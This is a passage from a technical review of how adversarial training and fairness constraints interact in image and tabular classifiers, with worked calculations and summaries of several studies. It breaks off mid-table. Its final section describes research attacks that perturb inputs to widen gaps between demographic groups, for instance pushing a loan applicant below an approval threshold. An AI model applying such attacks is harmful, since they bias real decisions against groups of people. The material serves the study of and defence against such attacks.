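The overall rate of positive outcomes is 82% in the example and would fall to 50% if half the audience belonged to group S. Under demographic parity, the rate would be the same for any mix of groups. Adversarial training changes individual inputs but not the mix of groups, so it does not directly protect against this kind of instability.

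## How adversarial training can widen gaps

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool on average, but some kinds of input gain much more protection than others, and some lose a lot of accuracy when nobody is attacking. Most of the evidence comes from comparing output classes, such as cats and cars, in datasets that contain no information about people. The mechanisms behind these gaps could also affect groups of people, but only under certain conditions.

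### Cats and cars

Xu and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once on images altered by PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They measured natural and robust error for each class. The table shows the two classes with the most errors after ordinary training and the two with the fewest.

| Class | Natural error, ordinary training | Natural error, adversarial training | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training |
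|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rates for both cats and cars on unchanged images. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, while their ratio fell only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. Xu and colleagues ask whether the wider gap is just a consequence of lower accuracy overall.

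Under attack, the gap in error between cats and cars was 48.4 percentage points. More than half of that gap, 28.7 points, came from natural error, and the rest came from boundary error. An attacker could change the adversarially trained model's prediction on 73% of the cat images it classified correctly, compared with 30% of the car images.

Before adversarial training, every class had a robust error of 100%. Xu and colleagues propose two standards of fairness, equal natural error and equal robust error across classes. The undefended model meets the second, but this has little value because the model fails on every attacked image. An attack with a much smaller budget might have revealed differences between classes.

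Adversarial training reduced the robust error of all four classes, so none of them is worse off under attack. The harm falls on unchanged images, and whether a class gains overall depends on how often someone attacks it. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the cat images, always with the full budget. The two models then make equally many errors about cats when

11.3(1 − q) + 100q = 34.8(1 − q) + 82.7q

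which gives q = 58%. Adversarial training therefore reduces errors about cats only if the attacker alters more than 58% of the cat images. The same calculation gives 33% for dogs, 6% for cars and 5% for ships. Researchers have documented almost no attacks of this kind outside their own experiments, so for most uses today the cat class would probably lose from adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers, with an ℓ2 budget and with randomized smoothing.

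### Why the harder class loses accuracy

To find out whether the gap is more than a side effect of lower accuracy, Xu and colleagues analysed a simple case with two equally common classes, each with inputs that follow a bell curve. One class is harder to classify because its inputs are more spread out, so more of them fall on the wrong side of any reasonable boundary. They prove that, compared with the linear classifier with the lowest natural error, the one with the lowest robust error makes more mistakes on unchanged inputs from the harder class and fewer on those from the easier class.

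A version with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the easier class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the harder class. The classifier predicts the harder class whenever the feature is above a cut-off. On unchanged inputs, a cut-off of −0.34 gives the fewest errors.

If an attacker can change the feature by up to 1, the most damaging attack raises every input from the easier class by 1 and lowers every input from the harder class by 1. Minimizing robust error is therefore the same as minimizing natural error with the centres at −1 and 1, and the best cut-off becomes 0.24.

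| Cut-off | Natural error, easier class | Natural error, harder class | Average | Robust error, easier class | Robust error, harder class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34, lowest natural error | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.24, lowest robust error | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The cut-off moves towards the harder class because the easier class is more tightly packed. With the centres at −1 and 1, there are about twice as many inputs from the easier class near the old cut-off as from the harder class. Raising the cut-off slightly therefore prevents about two mistakes on the easier class for each new mistake on the harder one.

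Adversarial training minimizes the average robust error. Here it lowers that average by only 2.3 points, and to do so it raises the harder class's robust error by 10 points, even though the two classes were almost equally vulnerable at the old cut-off. The gap in natural error also more than doubles, from 7.3 to 17.6 points, while the average natural error rises by only 1.6. Lower overall accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the wider gap, at least in this model.

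The theorem does not fully match the experiment, though. It predicts fewer natural errors in the easier class, but on CIFAR-10 the error rate for cars more than tripled. In the theorem's simple model, all features are equally informative, so adversarial training moves the cut-off without changing their relative weights. In a photograph, some features are much easier to disguise than others, and adversarial training also changes which ones the classifier uses, an important effect that the simple model leaves out.

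### When one class is rare

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, allowed features to differ in how informative they are. They also made the two classes equally spread out, so that neither is harder, and varied how common each class is. The majority class is R times as common as the minority class. For the best linear classifier, the natural error rates are

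minority error = Φ(−a + log R / r)

majority error = Φ(−a − log R / r)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number a is half the distance between the centres of the two classes, measured in standard deviations along the direction that the classifier uses. The number r is a norm, the length of the classifier's list of weights before any rescaling. It is large when the features give strong evidence about the class.

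Adversarial training reduces both a and r. It reduces a by changing the classifier's direction so that it no longer relies on features an attacker could easily overwhelm. This lowers accuracy for both classes, and would do so even if they were equally common. Reducing r makes log R / r larger, which increases errors in the minority class and reduces them in the majority class.

The second effect occurs because the best classifier uses both the input's features and the rarity of one class. When an attacker can alter the features, they become weaker evidence, so the classifier gives more weight to rarity and assigns the majority label to more of the ambiguous inputs.

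Hu and colleagues work through an example with 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong features average 1 in the minority class and −1 in the majority class. The other 48 are weak and average 0.5 and −0.5. The majority class is R = e² (about 7.4) times as common as the minority class, so log R = 2 and the minority makes up 12% of the data. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.75.

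With ordinary training, the classifier uses all 52 features:

a = √(4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5²) = √16 = 4

r = 2 × 4 = 8, so log R / r = 0.25

With robust training, the weak features get no weight, because the attacker can shift each one by more than its average of 0.5. The strong features remain, but an attack can reduce their average from 1 to 0.25:

a = √(4 × 1²) = 2

r = 2 × √(4 × 0.25²) = 1, so log R / r = 2

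The middle row of this table changes only the direction, to separate the two effects.

| Classifier | a | log R / r | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.25 | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| New direction, old norm | 2 | 0.25 | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Robust | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.003% |

The change of direction raises both error rates. The smaller norm then moves the boundary to the centre of the minority class, so half of that class is misclassified, while the majority class regains nearly all its lost accuracy. If the two classes were equally common, robust training would raise each class's error rate from 0.003% to only 2.3%.

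This is an extreme case, because the attacker can cancel most of the evidence in even the strong features. The robust classifier's robust error is 11.7%, hardly better than the 11.9% of a classifier that always gives the majority answer. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.6, the minority error would still be 23%, compared with 0.06% for the majority.

Hu and colleagues prove that whenever one class is rarer, the robust classifier has a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary one. This increase grows with the imbalance until the error on the rarer class reaches 50%. They connect the shrinking norm to regularization, a standard technique for keeping a model's weights small so that it doesn't fit noise.

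These results assume the data follow bell curves, where extreme values are very rare. Hu and colleagues also studied heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values are much more common. Robust training still reduced accuracy when the classes were equally common, but class imbalance affected the gap in a fundamentally different way than it did with bell curves.

The Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, shows one way this can happen. Very high values on it are almost equally likely in both classes, whereas on a bell curve a high enough value is strong evidence for the minority class, however rare that class is. Suppose the classes differ in one feature, with the majority centred at −1, the minority at 1, and a scale of 1 for both. If the majority is more than about 5.8 times as common, no cut-off makes fewer errors than always giving the majority answer. Ordinary training then misclassifies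 the whole minority class, so robust training cannot widen the gap further.

The minority that Hu and colleagues study is a class, such as patients with a rare disease among everyone who has a scan, not an ethnic group underrepresented in the scans.

### Patterns across models and budgets

Real models also have gaps when no class is rare. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained many networks on datasets with equal or similar numbers of images per class, and compared which classes each network classified poorly. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of strong and weak classes, was above 0.93 for every pair of designs on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the training procedure changed the pattern even less. The pattern was less stable for handwritten digits, where two designs had a similarity of only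 0.64.

An adversarially trained ImageNet network struggled with mostly the same classes as an ordinary one, but the gaps between classes were larger. Benz and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the data, and suggest that a network does worse on a class that looks like another, as dogs look like cats. Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* reaches a similar conclusion about CIFAR-100, where the gaps came mainly from how hard each class was to learn without any attack, and adversarial training magnified them.

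This increase can seem much larger by one measure than by another. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), the variance across CIFAR-10 classes was 28 times as large with adversarial training as with ordinary training, while the largest gap between two classes was 5 times as large. These figures describe much the same change, because variance is measured in squared units and the square root of 28 is about 5.3.

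A developer can also choose the strength of the attacks used in training. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four attack budgets, then attacked all of them with a budget of 16/255. This table shows one network design's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average, all ten classes |
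|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Stronger training raised the average by 12 points but made cats and deer easier to attack. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training reduced the robust error for cats. Here, each increase in the training budget made cats more vulnerable, much as shifting the cut-off did for the harder class in the one-feature example. Ma, Wang and Liu prove that the gap must grow in this way for a linear model with two classes if the more vulnerable class is at least as spread out as the other.

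The gap between classes also grew under PGD, a stronger attack, but for a different reason. When the same design was trained with a budget of 4/255, its average accuracy under PGD was only 3.3%, and the standard deviation across classes was about 2.6 percentage points. With a budget of 16/255, average accuracy rose to 23.9% and the standard deviation to about 12.4 points. The gap was smaller at 4/255 because that model failed on nearly everything, like the undefended model in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

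All of these tests used attack budgets of 16/255 or 20/255, which allow changes that people can often see. They do not measure how much the gap would widen with stronger training under an attack that nobody notices.

### Public robust models

A more recent paper, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), examined 22 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Several of the models date from 2019 to 2021, so the results only partly reflect the best current defences.

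Shah and colleagues estimate robustness without running an attack. For each image, they subtract the model's highest confidence in any wrong class from its confidence in the right one, set negative results to zero and multiply by √(π/2), or about 1.25. They treat this score as a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the model's answer, then average the scores within each class.

Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Shah and colleagues also found that more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, which they describe as a tension between robustness and fairness. The table averages their results for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench and the five with the lowest. The Gini coefficient measures relative inequality, with 0 meaning that all classes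 have equal scores.

| CIFAR-10 models | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most robust | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Five least robust | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The more robust models have a larger absolute gap but a smaller relative gap, and their weakest class has about three times as much protection. Someone who cared most about the weakest class would therefore choose the more robust models. Of all 17 models, the one with the smallest gap scored 0.05 for its weakest class, while the one with the largest gap scored 0.22.

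The score depends on a model's confidence as well as its robustness. Those two models have almost equal accuracy under attack, 73.7% and 72.9%, but average scores of 0.11 and 0.49. Scaling every class's score by the same factor also scales the gap by that factor, so some of the link between robustness and larger gaps may reflect greater confidence.

The gaps were much wider on ImageNet, and two of the five models had a score of zero for at least one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, though, so a model's score on its worst class is weak evidence of how it performs on a typical one.

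Comparing models on a leaderboard is also different from retraining one model with a larger budget, as Ma, Wang and Liu did. The best leaderboard models often have better designs or more training data, which can help every class. A developer with a fixed design and dataset may still have to choose between improving the average and improving the weakest class.

### From classes to groups of people

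When a decision boundary moves towards a class, the model misclassifies more of that class's members. The effect on a group of people is less certain, because most groups include members of both classes. If a lender's model shifts to approve fewer people, it wrongly refuses more of a group's applicants who would repay, but correctly refuses more of those who would default. The group's overall error rate could therefore rise or fall.

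We can extend the one-feature example to show this. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, A and B, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B belong to the harder class. Within each class, the feature has the same distribution in both groups.

| Cut-off | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap between groups | Gap within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34, lowest natural error | 10.6% | 6.3% | 4.4 points | 0 |
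| 0.24, lowest robust error | 15.4% | 4.8% | 10.6 points | 0 |

Robust training more than doubles the gap between the groups as measured by accuracy parity. There is no gap in equalized odds before or after training, because people in the same class have the same chance of an error whichever group they belong to. A gap between classes can therefore become a gap between groups when the groups contain different proportions of each class, but not every fairness measure detects it.

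Robust training could also make a classifier less accurate for a group by discarding the features that matter for its members. Suppose that Hu and colleagues' example with 52 features now has equally common classes and includes a group too small to affect the weights. In this group, the 48 weak features predict the class but the four strong ones do not. The ordinary classifier would get about 0.1% of the group wrong. The robust classifier ignores the weak features, so it would get 50% wrong, compared with 2.3% in the rest of the population. Because the group is so small, these errors would barely affect overall accuracy.

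This case is hypothetical, but it is closer to the usual worry about underrepresented groups than a comparison of cats and cars is. It would also produce a gap under equalized odds, since the small group would have a higher error rate within each class.

Few direct tests have used protected attributes. One used Adult Income, a set of American census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to Rivas and Frank, Sooksatra and Rivas found in 2021 that adversarial training on these records could increase unfairness, as measured by a metric based on equalized odds, and widen gaps in accuracy and robustness between classes.

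Rivas and Frank's 2026 experiment on Adult Income is the main evidence against carry-over, because adversarial training left the demographic parity gap between men and women almost unchanged on unaltered records, both in a neural network and in a simpler model. But the equal opportunity gap grew from 12.2 to 17.3 percentage points in the simpler model and from 8.0 to 8.7 in the neural network. These are averages of three runs, and the gaps varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so the increase in the simpler model is suggestive at best.

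The two studies may therefore be compatible, since equalized odds compares true positive rates and demographic parity does not. Someone who measured only demographic parity would conclude that adversarial training did not affect fairness here.

Robust training can also narrow a gap between groups. When Yurochkin and colleagues tested how a model scored names, robust training almost halved the gap in scores between names typical of white Americans and names typical of Black Americans, even when changes to the input were measured by ordinary straight-line distance. By limiting the effect of small changes to an input, the training may also have limited the effect of differences between names.

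*Fast & Fair*, a project on training fair neural networks, gives another reason to expect adversarial training to improve fairness. A model can be unfair because it has overfitted to accidental patterns in its training data that disadvantage a group. Adversarial training varies the examples, which makes these patterns harder to learn.

That argument is plausible for accidental patterns, but it does not cover bias in the labels. For example, training on slightly perturbed patient records would not have corrected the American health software, because the bias was in the costs it learned to predict.

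## How fairness constraints can increase vulnerability

Making a model fairer can also make it easier to fool. The main argument for this comes from Tran and colleagues, who studied classifiers trained for accuracy parity, the requirement that error rates be equal across groups. In their theory, the groups are the classes that the model predicts, not groups of people. The same is true in their experiments that use photographs of faces.

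### The argument in four steps

1. One class is more spread out than the other, so an ordinary classifier makes more mistakes about it.
2. A penalty for unequal error moves the decision boundary towards the compact class. The model then makes fewer mistakes about the spread-out class and more about the compact one.
3. Inputs in the compact class lie close together, so this move reduces the average distance from an input to the boundary.
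4. A small perturbation can therefore change more of the model's answers.

The penalty in the second step is an extra term in training:

minimize over θ: L(D) + λ · Σ | L(Dₐ) − L(D) |, summed over all groups a

Here L(D) is the average loss on all the training data, L(Dₐ) is the average loss on group a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes the total of the loss and the penalty. Suppose a model has average losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on two groups of equal size. Its overall loss is 0.4, and each group differs from that by 0.2, so with λ = 1 the total is 0.8. A model with a loss of 0.45 on both groups has a lower total, 0.45. But a model with a loss of 0.7 on both groups also has a lower total than the original, an extreme case of levelling down that leaves both groups worse off.

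### Three cut-offs

Tran and colleagues prove the effect for a classifier with one input value and two equally common classes, where the values in each class follow a bell curve. The compact class has mean μ₁ and standard deviation 1. The spread-out class has a higher mean, μ₂, and a larger standard deviation, K. The classifier chooses the spread-out class when the value is above a cut-off t.

The natural cut-off gives the fewest errors on unchanged inputs, and the robust cut-off gives the fewest under attack. Xu and colleagues had already compared these two. Tran and colleagues add the fair cut-off, which gives both classes the same natural error, and prove that

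μ₁ + ε ≤ t_fair ≤ t_natural ≤ t_robust ≤ μ₂ − ε

Starting from the natural cut-off, fairness and robustness therefore require moves in opposite directions. With g for the distance between the means, μ₂ − μ₁, the formulas are

t_fair = μ₁ + g / (K + 1)

t_robust = μ₁ + [ (K² + 1)ε − g + K√(2(K² − 1) ln K + (g − 2ε)²) ] / (K² − 1)

Setting ε to zero in the second formula gives the natural cut-off. The theorem applies when ε is at most g/2 and K is at most the smaller of exp((g − 2ε)²/2) and g/ε − 1.

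For example, let the means be −1 and 1, the standard deviations 1 and 2, and the budget ε = 0.2. The theorem then holds for any K up to about 3.6, including K = 2. The percentages in this table are calculated from the model, not experimental results.

| Cut-off | Natural error, compact class | Natural error, spread-out class | Average natural error | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, spread-out class | Average robust error |
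|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| Natural, 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 27.0% |
| Robust, 0.39 | 8.2% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 11.6% | 42.0% | 26.8% |

Moving from the natural to the fair cut-off removes a 24-percentage-point gap in natural error but raises the average robust error by 3.3 points. About two thirds of that increase comes from extra mistakes on unchanged inputs. The rest comes from boundary error, the mistakes that occur only under attack, which rises from 4.0% to 5.0%.

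The worst-off class does better under attack with the fair cut-off, where its robust error is 32.0%, compared with 38.9% at the natural cut-off and 42.0% at the robust one. A cut-off of −0.27, very close to the fair one, would lower this error further, to 29.7% in both classes. Whether fairness reduces robustness in this example therefore depends on whether we measure robustness by the average or by the worst-off class. Tran and colleagues' results about robust error concern the average.

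A developer could also close only part of the gap. A cut-off of −0.07 roughly halves the difference in natural error between the classes and gives an average robust error of 28.2%, about 1.3 points higher than at the natural cut-off. Tran and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty moves the boundary steadily from the natural cut-off to the fair one. Past a certain value of λ, strengthening the penalty has no further effect.

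### Average distance and flipped answers

In this example, the average distance from an input to the boundary is 1.45 at the fair cut-off, 1.53 at the natural one and 1.57 at the robust one. Tran and colleagues prove that the fair cut-off has the smallest average distance of any cut-off between the two means. They treat this distance as the main link between fairness and robustness.

This part of the theory doesn't need bell curves. If two equally common classes both have an error rate of e, the share of all inputs below the cut-off is

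½(1 − e) + ½e = ½

The fair cut-off is therefore the median of the data, which has the smallest average distance to the data points. The same argument works for curves of any shape, as long as there is one input value and the classes are equally common.

The inference from a shorter average distance to more flipped answers is weaker. An attack with a budget of 0.2 can only flip inputs within 0.2 of the boundary, but the average also depends on inputs much farther away. If the data had a wide gap around the median, the fair cut-off could have the smallest average distance and still have no boundary error. For bell curves, which have no such gap, Tran and colleagues prove separately that, under somewhat stricter limits on ε and K, the fair cut-off has the highest boundary error of the three.

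A large average distance is also not always good, because the average includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A cut-off of 100, for example, would be very far from almost every input but would misclassify half of them.

### Tests on images

Tran and colleagues then tested neural networks on three image datasets. They used UTKFace for two tasks, classifying people by ethnicity (five categories) and by age (nine bands). The other two datasets were CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. In every task, the classes the model predicts are also the groups whose error rates the penalty is meant to equalize.

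The experiments used a small six-layer network and two much larger standard designs, ResNet-50 and VGG-13. The main attack was RFGSM, a version of the fast gradient sign method that begins with a random step. An earlier version of the paper, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), also includes tests with PGD under an ℓ2 budget and averages each result over ten training runs.

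As λ increased, the gaps in error rates shrank, but the networks made more mistakes on unchanged images and their inputs seemed to lie much closer to the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues estimated this distance indirectly, from the difference between a network's two highest output probabilities, so a network that only became less confident would also appear to have a closer boundary.

The attack results are better evidence. When VGG-13 predicted ethnicity, the fair models' boundary errors were up to 9% larger than the ordinary model's. Tran and colleagues describe this as a relative increase, so a boundary error of 30%, for example, would rise to at most 32.7%. This effect is modest and is the largest they report for this task. However, the fair models also had higher natural error, which left fewer correct answers for an attacker to flip, so lower accuracy alone does not explain the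 rise in boundary error.

Two of the photographs illustrate the measure. The first was of a child, and the ordinary model predicted the correct age band, 0–10, both before and after an attack. The fair model was also correct before the attack, but predicted 50–60 after it. The second was of a woman aged 50–60. The ordinary model predicted 30–40 both before and after the attack, while the fair model predicted the correct age band before the attack and 10–15 after it.

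For the child, the fair model is clearly worse. For the woman, the fair model is right unless her photograph is attacked, while the ordinary model is always wrong. Boundary error counts her photograph against the fair model only, because the ordinary model was already wrong without an attack. Robust error counts it as a mistake for both models. A study that reports only boundary error can therefore make a fairness method look harmful when it has corrected some mistakes, even though those corrections fail under attack.

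The effect does not seem to depend on this particular penalty. Tran and colleagues also tried a method that raises each group's loss to a power before summing them, so that training concentrates on the groups with the largest losses. Boundary errors again rose as the gaps shrank, though applying the method weakly sometimes reduced natural error.

They also combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training. Training on stronger attacks offset some of the vulnerability, reducing robust error at every level of fairness they tried, but it greatly increased the number of mistakes on unchanged photographs.

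The boundary errors in these tests are for whole test sets, so they do not show which ethnic groups became easier to attack. The worst-off group could have gained even though the average got worse, as the worst-off class did in the calculated example.

### Limiting the influence of bad mistakes

Tran and colleagues suggest replacing the usual loss with a bounded one. The fairness penalty compares the groups' average losses, not their error rates, and most losses keep growing as an answer gets worse. A few extreme mistakes in the spread-out class can make its average loss so high that training has to move the boundary a long way to compensate.

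Their alternative is the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1. If the correct label y is −1 or 1 and the model's score is f(x), then

ramp loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)))

The product y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The table compares the ramp loss with two standard losses.

| y·f(x) | Answer | Log loss | Exponential loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
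| 2 | Clearly right | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Narrowly right | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| −1 | Wrong | 1.31 | 2.72 | 1 |
| −5 | Badly wrong | 5.01 | 148 | 1 |

The example with two bell curves shows how much this can matter. Suppose the loss on a mistake is proportional to the input's distance past the boundary, as is roughly true of the log loss for a very confident model. Equalizing the average losses then puts the cut-off at about −0.62, well past the fair cut-off of −0.33. The compact class has the higher natural error, 35% against 21%, and the average robust error is 33%. With a similarly confident model, the ramp loss is close to 1 for almost every mistake, so equal losses mean equal error rates. The cut-off returns to −0.33, and the average robust error returns to 30%.

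In this case the ramp loss makes the model both fairer and more robust because the penalty no longer overshoots, but the fair and natural cut-offs still conflict. In experiments with VGG-13 and ResNet-50 under RFGSM and PGD attacks, Tran and colleagues found that models trained with the ramp loss were fairer and more robust than those trained with the standard loss in the vast majority of cases.

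The ramp loss might leave errors on an underrepresented group in place if many of the badly misclassified inputs come from that group. The loss is flat for these inputs, so a small improvement on one of them does not lower it, and training does not push the model to make that improvement. Whether this happens with real groups would be worth testing.

### When the theory applies

Whether fairness conflicts with robustness depends on the data, even in the model used in 2022 by Tran and colleagues, who called the conflict unavoidable. If both classes are equally spread out, the fair, natural and robust cut-offs are the same, so making the classifier fair doesn't reduce its accuracy or robustness.

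The theorem also assumes that the classes are equally common, so it does not cover underrepresentation. The figures in the next table, which are also calculations, use the same two bell curves and the same budget of 0.2, but vary how common the spread-out class is. The fair cut-off stays at −0.33 because it depends only on the error rate within each class.

| Spread-out class, share of data | Natural cut-off | Average robust error, natural cut-off | Average robust error, fair cut-off | Spread-out class's robust error, natural cut-off | Spread-out class's robust error, fair cut-off |
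|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.67 | 20.5% | 30.9% | 47.5% | 28.5% |
| Half | 0.24 | 27.0% | 30.3% | 38.9% | 28.5% |
| Two thirds | −0.33 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

When the spread-out class is underrepresented, requiring fairness raises the average robust error by more than 10 points, about three times as much as when the classes are equally common. But it lowers the underrepresented class's robust error by 19 points. When the spread-out class is twice as common as the other, the natural cut-off is already fair, so there is no conflict.

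Tran and colleagues also assume that the classes are the groups, which they say in the 2022 version is to simplify the exposition. A lender would achieve accuracy parity between classes if it wrongly refused reliable applicants at the same rate as it wrongly approved those who will default, but few people would call that fairness between groups.

The result can still apply to groups of people. Suppose, as in the earlier example of adversarial training, that the two groups are equally large and the spread-out class makes up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Accuracy parity between the groups then requires equal error rates in the two classes, so the fair cut-off is again −0.33 and the average robust error rises by the same 3.3 points.

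Other fairness measures lead to different results for these two groups. Equalized odds again holds at every cut-off, so a developer who wanted it could keep the natural cut-off without losing robustness.

Demographic parity moves the boundary away from the data. Unless it gives everyone the same answer, a single cut-off equalizes the groups' rates of positive decisions only at −3, where about 98% of each group gets the positive answer. The average distance to the boundary then doubles to 3.0, and boundary error falls from 4.0% to 0.7%. By Tran and colleagues' measure of distance, this fairness constraint makes the model far more robust, but the classifier is useless because it is wrong half the time.

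Real classifiers also have many inputs, so training can change which features a model relies on as well as its cut-off. Removing a feature that is both unfair and easy to perturb could improve both fairness and robustness, a possibility the one-input model excludes.

### Evidence from other studies

Independent replications of Tran and colleagues' experiments, successful or failed, are hard to find. Later work sometimes cites the result without retesting it. For instance, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) uses it as evidence that fairness can reduce robustness. It adds that fairness methods often give underrepresented groups more influence over the model, which can make those groups easier to attack.

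Lazzaro and colleagues' tests of image search offer some indirect evidence about groups of people. Of the two models altered to reduce racial bias, FairCLIP was easier to attack than standard CLIP, while CLIP-DEB was about as vulnerable as standard CLIP. Vulnerability may therefore depend more on the method used to reduce bias than on whether a developer tried to reduce it.

Rivas and Frank used a different fairness measure, demographic parity between men and women, and combined it with adversarial training on census records. Adding the fairness constraint did not make successful attacks more common. In the simpler model, attacks could reverse 1.9% of correct answers with the constraint and 2.4% without it. In the neural network, they could reverse 3.0% with it and 3.3% without it. The constrained models were less accurate under attack, by 4.6 and 3.1 percentage points respectively, because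 they already made more mistakes before any attack. This is some evidence against a general rule that fairness constraints move people closer to the decision boundary, but adversarial training may have hidden such an effect.

Chai and Wang, who argue that fairness and robustness can support each other, tested three kinds of fairness method without adversarial training. They used data on income, reoffending, credit and celebrity faces, with groups defined by race, sex or age. None of the methods made the models more resistant to attacks designed to widen the gaps between groups. The tests do not show whether the fairness methods made ordinary attacks easier, because those attacks are designed to cause errors rather than to widen gaps.

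The best evidence that enforcing equalized odds can increase vulnerability concerns data poisoning rather than adversarial perturbations. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who controls how part of the training data is sampled or labelled. Such an attacker could reduce the accuracy of a model trained under a fairness constraint considerably more than that of an unconstrained model.

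They attribute this to giving groups of different sizes equal importance. If a lender's training data contained 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B, an attacker who corrupted 20 records from group B would alter less than 2% of the data but 10% of that group's data. A constraint that requires equal error rates gives those 20 records much more influence. This mechanism depends directly on underrepresentation, whereas the one Tran and colleagues describe depends on how spread out the classes are.

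A more decisive test of Tran and colleagues' claim would train the same network with and without a fairness constraint, using no adversarial training, on a task where the groups differ from the labels. It would measure each group's natural error and its robust error at several perturbation budgets. Rivas and Frank did not run the fairness-constrained ordinary training that this comparison needs, but they call it an important control.

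## Attacks that target fairness

An attacker can also use small perturbations to make a model treat groups of people more unequally, whether or not its accuracy changes. Chai and Wang suggest that attackers might do this to damage trust in a model or to profit from decisions biased against a group. All the attacks described here come from researchers' experiments, and they concern groups of people rather than output classes.

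### Widening the gap

An ordinary attack raises the model's loss, so the attacker needs to know the correct answer for each input. An attack on demographic parity needs to know each person's group instead. If f(x) is the model's score for a person, between 0 and 1, the attacker maximizes

gap = | average of f(x) in group A − average of f(x) in group B |

Chai and Wang call the group with the higher average the advantaged one. Suppose this is group A, and the groups have n_A and n_B members. For one member of each group, with everyone else's score held fixed, the gap is

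f(x) / n_A + constant, for a member of group A

−f(x) / n_B + constant, for a member of group B

The attack therefore raises every score in group A and lowers every score in group B, whether or not the applicants would repay a loan. The reliable applicant from the first example scored 626 against a threshold of 620, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could move that score by seven points. If the applicant belongs to group B, the attack lowers the score to 619 and the lender refuses the loan. If the applicant belongs to group A, the attack raises the score to 633 and the lender still approves the loan.

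An attacker who wanted to widen the gap in approval rates but could alter only a few applications would target the smaller group, because each decision has a larger effect on that group's rate. With 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, reversing one approval in group B widens the gap by 0.5 percentage points, while reversing one refusal in group A widens it by 0.1.

Chai and Wang describe a model that looks fair until someone attacks it. The model predicts sex from photographs in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity images, with age as the protected attribute. The gap in true positive rates between young and old people was 0.03 on unchanged inputs and 0.86 under a fairness attack with a budget of 0.1.

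Chai and Wang call this budget small, but changes of this size may be visible. If the inputs are pixel values from 0 to 1, the budget allows changes of about 26 brightness steps out of 255, more than three times the 8 steps that people usually noticed in the bird photographs. The example is good evidence that a gap can be small on unchanged inputs and much larger under attack, but it is weaker evidence that nobody would see the attack.

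An attacker can also target equalized odds by maximizing the sum of two gaps in average score between groups, one among people who would repay and one among people who would default. Chai and Wang prove that a completely successful attack on demographic parity also produces the largest possible violation of equalized odds. They explain in their appendix that the reverse does not hold, although in their abstract they call attacks on different fairness measures equivalent.

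Suppose an attacker in the loan example makes every decision about group A wrong and every decision about group B right. The true and false positive rates then each differ by 100 percentage points between the groups. But the lender still approves 40% of each group (those who would default in group A and those who would repay in group B), so demographic parity holds exactly.

### Where fairness attacks and ordinary attacks agree

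Each group contains four kinds of applicant, depending on whether they would repay and whether the lender approves them. This table shows which way each attack pushes their scores. The counts come from the original loan example, with one threshold for everyone.

| Applicants | Number | Fairness attack | Ordinary attack | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay, approved | 540 | Up | Down | No |
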